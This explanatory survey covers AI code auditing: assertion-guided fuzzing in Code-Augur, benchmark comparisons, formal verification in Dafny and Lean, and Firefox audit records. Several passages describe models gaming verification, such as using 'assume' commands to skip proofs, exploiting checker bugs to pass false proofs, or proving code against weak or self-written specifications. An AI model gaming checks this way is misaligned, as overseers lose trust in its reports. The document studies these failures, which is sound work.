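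The competition also didn't test whether executing code makes an auditing model less likely to miss the same mistakes that a code-writing model makes. The targets were established open-source projects, and the organisers crafted most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, often inspired by old bugs. The systems may have shared blind spots with one another, but they weren't auditing code written by a model.

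## A benchmark study of fuzzing the auditor's own assumptions

Code-Augur, which Luo and colleagues presented in June 2026, aims its fuzzer at code the model has judged secure, whereas the competition's systems fuzzed whole programs or code a model had flagged.

Agents that run code only to confirm suspicions leave their verdicts of "secure" untested, and Luo and colleagues argue that these verdicts are the harder ones to get right. One path that leads to a failure is enough to show that a line is vulnerable, but to show that it is secure, an agent has to be right about every path that reaches it, and agents tend to follow only a few plausible ones. A fuzzer tries many more paths, but it has no information about which states the programmers meant to rule out. Code-Augur therefore makes the model write the assumption behind each "secure" verdict into the code as an assertion, which the fuzzer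 can then try to violate.

### From a clean verdict to an assertion

The audit has five steps:

1. The agent reads the code, its documentation and its build files, and writes a threat model. This lists what an attacker controls and which variables matter for security.
2. It picks a location and considers how an attacker might break an assumption there. If the attack looks plausible, the location becomes a bug candidate. If not, the agent adds an assertion stating the condition that makes the code secure.
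3. A fuzzer runs the modified program and looks for an input that breaks the assertion.
4. The agent examines each violation. A dangerous one becomes a bug candidate. A harmless one means that the agent misunderstood the code, so it corrects the assertion.
5. The system reports a candidate only if it has an input that causes the failure through an entry point an attacker could use.

In the Little CMS example from the first section, the guard against mismatched colour formats lets a wildcard through. A later check in the same function makes the code look safe anyway. It compares the colour space's channel count with the count used inside the conversion, but ignores the incoming pixel format. An agent that overlooks the wildcard would clear the function on the assumption that the pixel format and the colour space have the same number of channels:

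```
assert(fmt.channels == cs.channels);
```

The crafted 13-channel profile breaks this assertion while the library is still setting up the conversion. The out-of-bounds read happens in a later call, in a different source file. The assertion is therefore an easier target for the fuzzer than the crash, and the agent can trace the mismatch forward to the memory error. Code-Augur stops the program only the first time an input breaks an assertion, so the fuzzer can later continue past that point and search for the crash.

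### The distance signal

Most fuzzers are guided by coverage, meaning they keep an input to alter further if it runs code that no earlier input ran. Coverage is little help in breaking an assertion about a number. For example, gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers, has an array with room for 184 satellites, and the agent asserted that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184. Inputs that report 20, 150 and 180 satellites may all run the same code, so the fuzzer would not favor the last one, even though it is closest to breaking the assertion.

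Code-Augur adds a measure of how close an input came to breaking an assertion. For an assertion that one number must stay below another, the distance is the absolute difference between them. In C and C++, each assertion has 16 counters, and the fuzzer treats a change in them like newly covered code. One counter records that an input reached the assertion, one records that an input broke it, and 14 cover ranges of distance that grow logarithmically. The three gpsd inputs have distances of 164, 34 and 4. If these fall into different ranges, the fuzzer keeps each input as a starting point for the next and can gradually reach 185.

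Java has a similar signal, but Go and Rust don't yet have one. The signal also can't help much with an equality like the one in Little CMS. The difference is zero for every input that satisfies the equality, so the fuzzer can detect that it has reached the assertion but not that it is getting closer to breaking it.

It is also uncertain how much such signals help where they do apply. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write similar progress hints for AFL++, a standard fuzzer, and tested them on 72 planted vulnerabilities whose code the fuzzer could already reach, with ten 24-hour runs. The fuzzer triggered 38 without hints, 34 with model-written hints and 37 with human-written hints. The model-written hints made it faster on 16 vulnerabilities and slower on others.

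This is partly because time the fuzzer spends following one hint is not available for others. With the human-written hints, the fuzzer reached one vulnerable spot in OpenSSL over a billion times, up from about 18 million. It reached another about half as often as before and took hours longer to trigger the fault there. The same could happen with Code-Augur, which places many assertions in one program. Luo and colleagues did not test the fuzzer without the distance signal. However, their assertions also detect bad states that would otherwise go unnoticed, which progress hints don't do.

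### What still depends on the model

The fuzzer can test only the assumptions the model writes down. If the agent had asserted that neither channel count in Little CMS exceeds 16, the crafted profile would have satisfied the assertion and the bug would have remained.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on Code-Augur, warns that an agent that misunderstands a component will write its misunderstanding into the repository. As with the tests that protected a bug in `StringUtils.equals`, the fuzzer can't expose the misunderstanding if the code behaves as the agent expects. The commentary also describes the threat model as a single point of failure, since an attack surface missing from it may get no assertions.

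The model also decides whether a violation is harmless. If it mistakes a real bug for a harmless violation, it will weaken a correct assertion and discard the evidence of the bug. The commentary raises a related concern, that an agent may make a long and costly series of wrong corrections.

The choice of inputs is more independent because Code-Augur uses ordinary fuzzers, but some newer designs reduce that independence. In *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs that generate inputs for seven Java libraries. These generators covered significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of the seven. Adding coverage guidance and mutation brought them no significant benefit, although it did for every human-written generator. This is efficient, but if fuzzing relies almost entirely on the model's generator, it may never try an unusual input that the model didn't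 account for.

### Results on two benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur on 39 vulnerabilities planted for the AI Cyber Challenge and on 24 from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each set covers nine projects. The OSV vulnerabilities became public between February and April 2026, and the researchers kept only those with an input that reliably reproduces them.

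Claude Code and Atlantis, the competition's winning system, audited the same code. Each ran with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for up to four hours and $100 of model use per task. In the table, "known" bugs are on the benchmark's list, and "new" bugs are any others a system found.

| System and model | Competition, known (of 39) | Competition, new | OSV, known (of 24) | OSV, new | Average cost per audit |
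|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur, Claude | 33 | 26 | 8 | 50 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code, Claude | 32 | 12 | 10 | 26 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis, Claude | 25 | 11 | 9 (of 22) | 20 | $73.90 |
| Code-Augur, DeepSeek | 29 | 22 | 9 | 40 | $2.19 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek | 29 | 7 | 8 | 11 | $0.30 |
| Atlantis, DeepSeek | 21 | 14 | 8 (of 22) | 2 | $3.20 |

With Claude, Code-Augur found 59 bugs on the competition benchmark, compared with 44 for Claude Code and 36 for Atlantis. On the OSV benchmark it found 58, compared with 36 and 29. The tools ranked in the same order with DeepSeek, finding 51, 36 and 35 bugs on the competition benchmark and 49, 19 and 10 on the OSV benchmark. The totals include only bugs that an input reproduced.

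Claude Code can also run code, so the study compares different ways of using tools, not tool use against model review alone. The targets were established open-source projects, so the study, like the competition, didn't test whether a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

### Where the advantage comes from

Code-Augur found about as many of the known bugs as Claude Code did. With Claude, it found one more on the competition benchmark and two fewer on the OSV benchmark. Its advantage came entirely from new bugs. It found 76 across both benchmarks, while Claude Code found 38.

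On the OSV benchmark, Code-Augur missed 16 of the 24 known bugs while finding 50 others. New bugs are valuable to a project, but the share an auditor misses can be measured only on known bugs, because nobody has a complete list of the new ones.

The new bugs are also concentrated in a few projects. With Claude, Code-Augur found 37 of its 50 new OSV bugs in four versions of gpsd, where Claude Code found none. Claude Code found 24 of its 26 in assimp, a library for 3D models, where Code-Augur found 4. Without gpsd, Claude Code would lead on the OSV benchmark by 33 bugs to 19. With both projects excluded, Code-Augur would lead by 15 to 9.

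The evidence for a general advantage is somewhat better than this suggests, because across both models Code-Augur found new bugs in 12 of the 13 OSV code versions, compared with 5 for Claude Code. With DeepSeek, it would still lead by 24 to 16 on the OSV benchmark if gpsd were excluded.

The method of counting bugs may favour Code-Augur in gpsd. Luo and colleagues treated two crashes as the same bug if the top three locations in their stack traces matched. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when the program failed. More than ten gpsd functions loop over the satellite array, so one missing limit on the satellite count could crash several of them and count as several bugs. A mistake present in more than one version may also have counted more than once.

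Code-Augur with Claude cost 2.8 times as much per audit as Claude Code and found 46% more bugs. For the same money, Claude Code could have audited each project two or three times. The study didn't compare Code-Augur with those repeated audits, so it doesn't show whether the assertions are worth their cost.

Repeated audits might have found many more bugs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, an agent that looks for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that versions of AFuzz had found and reran the agent five times from the same starting points. The full version rediscovered the bugs in only 32 of 105 attempts, although it found 15 of the 21 at least once. This rate is low partly because the test used only bugs that an earlier run had been lucky enough to find, but it still suggests that a single audit misses many bugs by chance. Luo and colleagues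 ran each DeepSeek audit four times and averaged the results, but ran the Claude audits only once, so small differences in the Claude results mean little.

### Would review have found the same bugs?

Luo and colleagues credited each bug to the part of Code-Augur that directly exposed it. They credited a bug to "plain fuzzing" if it caused an ordinary crash in which no assertion failed.

| Benchmark and model | Broken assertion | Plain fuzzing | Code review | Total |
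|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, Claude | 21 | 9 | 29 | 59 |
| Competition, DeepSeek | 17 | 10 | 24 | 51 |
| OSV, Claude | 24 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| OSV, DeepSeek | 13 | 13 | 23 | 49 |

With Claude, broken assertions accounted for 36% of the bugs on the competition benchmark and 41% on the OSV benchmark. They contributed less with DeepSeek, which had trouble keeping track of the long task of writing and correcting assertions.

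These figures show that the loop works, but not that it found bugs review would have missed. As in the competition, the credit may only show which part found a bug first. Code review in Code-Augur found 29 competition bugs, while Claude Code found 44 without any of these assertions. An ordinary agent given the whole budget might therefore have found some of the bugs credited to the assertions.

The results for each task imply that, with Claude as the model, Claude Code's single audit also found between 27 and 30 of the 33 known competition bugs that Code-Augur found, so it missed at most six. If broken assertions exposed 36% of these 33 bugs, as they did for all 59, they exposed about 12, and Claude Code found at least half of those without them.

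Even the Little CMS example doesn't clearly distinguish the two systems. With Claude, both found the bug in one of the two Little CMS tasks and missed the bug in the other. With DeepSeek, only Code-Augur found the first bug.

A better test would be to switch off the assertions and give the rest of the system the same budget. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, ran this kind of experiment on a different design, the successor to their competition system. One agent lists suspected faults, another dismisses those it considers impossible, and a third writes inputs to trigger the rest. One fuzzer runs in the background on the whole target, and another works on each suspected fault, running the model's inputs and altering those that fail. The researchers tested the system on the 40 vulnerabilities in C from the competition's final, then removed one part at a time:

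| Version | Vulnerabilities found (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36 |
| Without background fuzzing | 35 |
| Without the agent that dismisses suspicions | 30 |
| Without tools that show what the program did when run | 28 |
| Without fuzzing of suspected faults | 19 |

Background fuzzing, the most independent search in the system, found only one additional vulnerability. It also cut the average time of successful searches of recent changes from 24 minutes to 12. Fuzzing the suspected faults made a much larger difference, but this fuzzer also runs the model's own inputs. Disabling it removes both confirmation and random variation, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

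The fuzzer did correct the agent once, by finding a vulnerability in Wireshark that the agent had dismissed. The system uses dismissed suspicions to create starting inputs for fuzzing, in case the model was wrong, and one of these inputs led the fuzzer to the fault. The agent rejected more than 900 suspicions, and only this one was among the 36 vulnerabilities found. The agent had instructions to dismiss a suspicion only when it was certain, so fuzzing dismissed suspicions may matter more for a less cautious auditor.

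### Unreported vulnerabilities and lasting assertions

Outside the benchmarks, Luo and colleagues ran Code-Augur on seven widely used projects and reported 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them when the study appeared. Half of the 22 were in gpsd. The researchers checked each report by hand, because they also accepted faults that don't cause a crash. One such fault was in chisel, a tool for tunnelling network traffic, where the access rules used patterns that could match part of an address instead of all of it.

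These are useful finds in well-tested software, but no other system audited the same code for comparison. Luo and colleagues judge that many of the faults depend on inputs an agent would be unlikely to think of while reading the code. One such input is a malformed gpsd packet that fails a length check, after which the program logs a warning and continues. Triggering that fault takes an unusual packet, but a careful reader could also notice that the function does not return after logging the warning.

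An assertion stays in the code after the audit. Luo and colleagues illustrate the benefit by following the satellite limit through four months of gpsd's history. The developers' first patch limited the loop in one function. This stopped the crash, so the patch would have passed a check for crashes alone. But other code still stored unchecked counts from incoming packets, so the assertion would still have failed. Later patches limited the count in about ten receiver drivers. Finally, a receiver that really can report 230 satellites exceeded the limit of 184, and the developers enlarged the array.

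Assertions like this can also work without a fuzzer. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes LISA, which generates sequences of calls to a library and uses a model to write conditions that should hold between them. As in property-based testing, the model doesn't have to predict exact outputs. LISA detected nine more reintroduced historical bugs than an earlier tool that also used a model to write unit tests. LISA targets wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, like Django's two-digit year.

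### Agents that steer or replace the fuzzer

An agent can also make a fuzzer more effective by directing its search. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 200 unique Linux kernel crashes found by combining models with fuzzing.

One of the bugs was in code that sends a network packet through several devices. The code makes a copy for each device except the last, which gets the original. If another thread adds a device at the wrong moment, the code treats two devices as the last one, and the kernel uses the original packet again after freeing its memory. This bug survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing and code review. Coverage did not register any progress for the fuzzer to follow, because both pieces of code ran normally until their timing collided. The agent identified the related functions and directed the fuzzer to spend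 more time on them together.

This supports using a model's understanding to guide a search that the model couldn't do by reading code. But Bajaj and colleagues describe their experience rather than a controlled experiment, so it isn't clear how many of the crashes the same fuzzer would have found without an agent.

AFuzz replaces the fuzzer with an agent. The agent starts from an old bug, works out the underlying mistake, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and writes code to test each suspected bug. In about a month, it found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Park and Yun ran a conventional JavaScript fuzzer for 72 hours, and it found no bugs.

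In one case, the old bug came from storing a count in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in a different compiler inside V8. Triggering the new bug took two branch tables that led to the same place, each with 33,000 entries, for a total of 66,000. The old bug's test program was in JavaScript and the new one's was in WebAssembly, so random changes to the first were very unlikely to produce the second.

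AFuzz runs code only to confirm suspected bugs, the practice Luo and colleagues criticise. It still finds bugs in heavily tested code because each old bug it starts from gives it a different reason to suspect the code. When Park and Yun removed the old bugs and let the agent choose where to look, three runs costing about $1,000 each found two bugs in total, compared with nine when the agent had the old bugs. In the runs without old bugs, 19% to 27% of the agent's ideas overlapped with ones it had already explored, compared with 1% to 8% otherwise.

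## Case reports and benchmarks on formally verified code

A fuzzer can break an assertion like Code-Augur's, but it takes a formal checker to show that the assertion holds for every input.

### How a checker verifies a function

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in checker. This function, adapted from an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), adds the numbers from 1 to n:

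```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which callers must satisfy. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function must then deliver. The invariants are statements that must be true before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny accepts the function only if it can prove three things about them:

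1. The invariants hold at the start. Both variables are 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 = 0.
2. Each pass preserves them. If the total is k(k + 1)/2, adding k + 1 makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.
3. They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point k is at least n, and the first invariant limits it to at most n, so k equals n.

Dafny also has to prove that the loop ends. Verus does similar work for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or model writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

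If a model swapped the two lines inside the loop, each pass would add k instead of k + 1, and the second proof would fail. A language model reviewer might well accept a fluent comment explaining why the loop is correct, but the checker's result doesn't depend on comments.

A model can still try to avoid the proof. Dafny has commands such as `assume`, which make the verifier accept a statement without proof, and Breen and colleagues reject any file that contains them. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and that list needs checking too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short false proof that exploited a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled version. The axiom list exposed the problem because it included an extra axiom that treats the results of compiled code as correct.

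Checkers also have bugs. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that in July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and a second, independently written checker. The developers fixed the kernel within days, but Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more cases because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs.

### A proved sorting routine that loses elements

A much more ordinary problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a model writes this sorting routine, with a postcondition requiring the output to be in order:

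```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
  for k := 0 to |a|
    invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  {
    if |b| == 0 || b[|b|-1] <= a[k] { b := b + [a[k]]; }
  }
}
```

The routine keeps a number only if it is at least as large as the last one it kept, so given [3, 1, 2], it returns [3]. The proof is valid because every list the routine can return is in order. A single run on [3, 1, 2] would have shown that the routine drops numbers it should have sorted.

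Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would not be enough, because a routine that returned only zeros would pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same values, each the same number of times:

```
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line, the proof fails, because the routine loses a value whenever it skips one.

An empty specification is weaker still, because without a postcondition Dafny would check that the routine terminates and never reads outside a list, but not what it returns. Specifications can also be too strict or wrong. These errors are easier to notice if the code is correct, because the proof then usually fails.

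### How often models succeed

In 2025, writing proofs was still hard for models. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models specifications and had them write both the code and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Other benchmarks also have the model write the specification. *VERINA* (2025) and *VeriContest* (2026) score code, specification and proof separately and together. In May 2026 the strongest model on VeriContest wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2% and accepted proofs for 13.8%. It got all three right for 6.8%.

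By October, proofs were no longer the obstacle on this benchmark. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the supplied code and specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Switching to Lean probably wasn't the main reason for this success, because the same model failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when it used the benchmark's original verifier.

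These proofs relied on specifications that experts had reviewed. When a model works from a prose description, the specification is now probably the weakest of the three parts.

### Verified programs that fail tests

How often a verified program fails tests depends heavily on its specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a published method for generating Dafny programs. On the HumanEval tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of the verified programs (22%) failed them.

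Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, which a model also writes. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) on another. Inadequate specifications are a likely cause, but the study didn't separate them from errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

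Breen and colleagues reviewed the specifications for their competition problems before supplying them. Their agent, which repairs its program using Dafny's error messages, verified 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The researchers treat performance on the original contest tests as a separate measure. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed those tests, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer.

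The specifications did not limit time or memory, so the agent could choose slow algorithms that were easy to prove correct. Dafny's translation to Python also caused some of the slowness. The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but a program that times out may never have reached an input it would get wrong. In a security audit, slowness can itself be a fault, because an attacker may be able to stall a server with one difficult request.

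### Where faults remained in verified software

Three studies tested larger verified programs and traced the faults they found. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers, including the partly verified CompCert. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports on fuzzing lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in 2026.

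| Software | Faults in proved code | Unproved code | Specification | Checker or its tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (wrong output only) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers. The six wrong-output bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end, which processes the source code first. One made `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to false instead of true.

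The other two bugs happened because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. The proof therefore allowed numbers that don't fit. In practice, the assembler caught them.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stage, which optimises the program, even after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler had bugs in that stage. They also never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. This is more encouraging for comparing programs' outputs than Knight and Leveson's result, perhaps because compilers differ greatly in how they represent a program internally.

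Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the distributed systems and found no faults in the proved protocols. The 11 faults in unproved code were mostly in the layer that connects the protocols to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, crashed when a network read returned only part of a request, because its code relied on each read returning a whole one. Verdi also crashed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from proved code used up the stack memory. The table lists this second crash under unproved code because the proof didn't cover memory use.

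One checker fault, in IronFleet's build tool, was worse than any of these. The tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the underlying prover had crashed. It then reported that the program had passed, regardless of what the program contained.

The lean-zip report is the closest of the three to an AI code audit, because agents had written the code and another agent, Claude, tested it. One of the library's main theorems states that decompressing the output of the compressor gives back the original data, for inputs under a gigabyte. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million executions, and found two faults:

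- The archive parser, which nobody had verified, trusted the file size stated in an archive's header. A 156-byte file claiming to contain exabytes of data made the program run out of memory.
- Lean's own runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes to the requested size of an array. For the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and can then write past them.

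The fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code. The proofs may be only part of the reason, since Lean's design already rules out many such faults. The fuzzers would probably have missed wrong output that caused no crash. The decompression theorem doesn't fully rule out wrong output either, because on its own it would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged.

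These studies suggest directing fuzzing in a partly verified program at the specification, the checker's tools and the code bordering the proved parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these areas, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults they found.

### When the author model writes the specification

If the model that wrote the code also writes the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, as it can in model-written tests. A checker would then prove that the code meets the specification, even though both are wrong.

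Merely seeing the code can have a similar effect. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about counting the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The figure starts as one cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it. The code correctly returned `2*n*(n-1)+1`. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. It would also have succeeded if the code and postcondition had shared the same wrong formula. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote a better specification that defined the count step by step, but the checker couldn't complete the proof.

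Wang and colleagues then gave three models the requirement together with C code that might be wrong. The models wrote specifications, and Frama-C checked the code against them. The last two columns divide the accepted faulty programs by what was wrong with the specification.

| Model | Correct programs accepted (of 500) | Faulty programs accepted (of 903) | Specification followed the fault | Specification too weak |
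|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 35 |

With every model, more of the accepted faults came from specifications that followed the faulty code than from weak specifications. The researchers used test cases to sort the faults automatically, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

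If half of all programs were faulty, the table's rates imply that about 87% of the programs accepted with GPT-5.5's specifications would be correct, compared with about 61% with GPT-5.4-mini's. A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because even with GPT-5.5's specifications, verification rejected three quarters of the correct programs.

With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C accepted none of the faulty programs with nested loops, but also only 5 of 172 correct ones. Most proofs of such programs fail whatever the specification. A model that could complete these proofs would get more correct programs accepted, and probably also more faulty ones whose specifications repeat the fault.

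### Independent specifications

A checker needs loop invariants as well as a specification, and the invariants depend on the code. This complicates the obvious remedy of writing the specification without seeing the code. When Wang and colleagues gave the models only the requirement and the function's signature, the share of correct programs accepted fell from 18% to 9%.

Only the precondition and postcondition need to be independent. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail, so even a model that misunderstands the task can safely write the invariants. One could therefore fix the precondition and postcondition first, then let a model see the code and add the rest. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code. The number of faulty programs with a faithful specification that exposed the fault rose only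 from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Several rounds of revision raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revising.

In that design, the model could still change its first draft to match the code. Breen and colleagues prevent this by requiring every original precondition and postcondition to remain in the final file. None of these studies tested that rule together with specifications written before the code, but the combination looks promising.

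A specification from a different source can be wrong too. *CLEVER* (2025) requires code to satisfy a hidden specification written by a person, so a model can't pass by proving its code against its own misunderstanding. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found errors in 80 of its 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all the findings.

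Of the 80, 48 involved mistakes in using Lean. A common one was to write "the list is non-empty and the result is its maximum" instead of "if the list is non-empty, the result is its maximum". No program can satisfy the first version when the list is empty.

Proving code against these specifications exposed only about half of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 proved its code correct against 34 flawed specifications, and did so more often when the error weakened the specification. Comparing each specification with a second one, which a model had written separately based on the prose description, exposed most of the errors. The comparison also revealed 13 cases where the two specifications reflected different but reasonable readings of the description, which someone would have to settle with whoever wanted the program.

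### Checking for empty specifications

Comparing specifications has a weakness of its own. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

(f satisfies P on all inputs) ↔ (f satisfies Q on all inputs)

If no program can satisfy either specification P or specification Q, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so it holds even if P and Q have nothing in common. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest requiring a working program for each specification to show that it can be satisfied.

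Empty specifications are easier to detect. Vempaty and colleagues use a check that takes less than 10 milliseconds and rejects a function unless a postcondition refers to something defined in the separate specification. In an early version of their system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check. But the check is crude, because it would reject `SumTo`, whose postcondition is a plain formula, and accept a function whose postcondition refers to a condition that is always true.

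### Testing the specification

A tester can check a postcondition much like a program, by turning it into executable code and running it on pairs of inputs and outputs. It should accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. For the sorting routine, pairing the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [3] would expose the weak postcondition. The tester can easily make wrong outputs by deleting, repeating or changing values in a correct one.

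These tests find problems that neither proofs nor ordinary tests reveal. On one benchmark, 1,316 of Vempaty and colleagues' programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also had specifications that passed such checks. The other programs may be correct, but their specifications might miss a fault introduced later. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three postconditions for the same method, one too weak, one too strong and one correct. The method passed the checker with all three, and test cases exposed the two bad ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a way to tell the model which clause is too weak or too strong, so that it can revise that clause.

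Such tests are not always practical. Serbanuta and colleagues could fully test 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. Some of the others covered too many values to check one by one, and some had tests that never finished, so agents reviewed all or a sample of these specifications instead.

Mutation testing can also test a specification, by checking whether the proof still succeeds after a change to the program. IronFleet's code ignored repeated copies of a client's request, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and hadn't meant the proof to cover this feature. The researchers' tool for making such changes at random needed an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the feature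 in a way that still passed.

Tests of a specification, like tests of code, can repeat the author's misunderstanding, so Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers other than the specification's author write them.

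## Records from audits of real software

Most software in use has no formal specification to prove or test it against. An audit therefore usually relies on an input that makes the program misbehave, and the maintainers decide whether the misbehaviour is a fault. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published figures on such audits, which give a fair amount of information about precision but almost none about recall.

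### Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to search for unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. After twenty minutes, the model found its first, a use of freed memory in the JavaScript engine. One researcher reproduced the bug in a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues validated it again before Anthropic reported it. By then the model had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without a person validating each case.

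Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files in Firefox and sent 112 reports to Mozilla. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* counts 22 security advisories and 90 other bugs, and according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 of them. So nearly every report described a real bug, but only about a fifth described a vulnerability. Mozilla didn't need Anthropic's manual check because it had test cases it could run itself. It said it trusted the reports because of those test cases, the detailed proofs of concept and the suggested patches.

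*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla then built for itself. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 only read high-risk code, had produced too many false alarms to use at scale. The new system runs on Mozilla's fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla tells an agent that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asks for a test case that triggers it. The claim may often be false, and a model that could only read code would probably respond with many false alarms. Because the agent has to produce a working test, Mozilla can prompt it this aggressively, which may also raise recall.

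Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that this system had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It bases that rating on symptoms such as a sanitizer's report of an out-of-bounds access, usually without building an attack.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from running code, because Mozilla credits both better models and better systems around them, and the two improved together. Mozilla also doesn't report how many suspected bugs the agents failed to reproduce, some of which may have been real.

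Mozilla published a breakdown by method for April, when it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The agents found roughly 345, outsiders reported 41, and about 37 came from other internal techniques such as fuzzing. Those 37 are the closest evidence in the Firefox record of what independent search contributes, but Mozilla doesn't say whether the agents had examined the same code and missed them.

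### Anthropic's reports to other projects

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of what its models find in open-source software. The count had reached 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, reproducing each issue, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid.

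This high rate comes from firms working with Anthropic, not from the maintainers, and it counts duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

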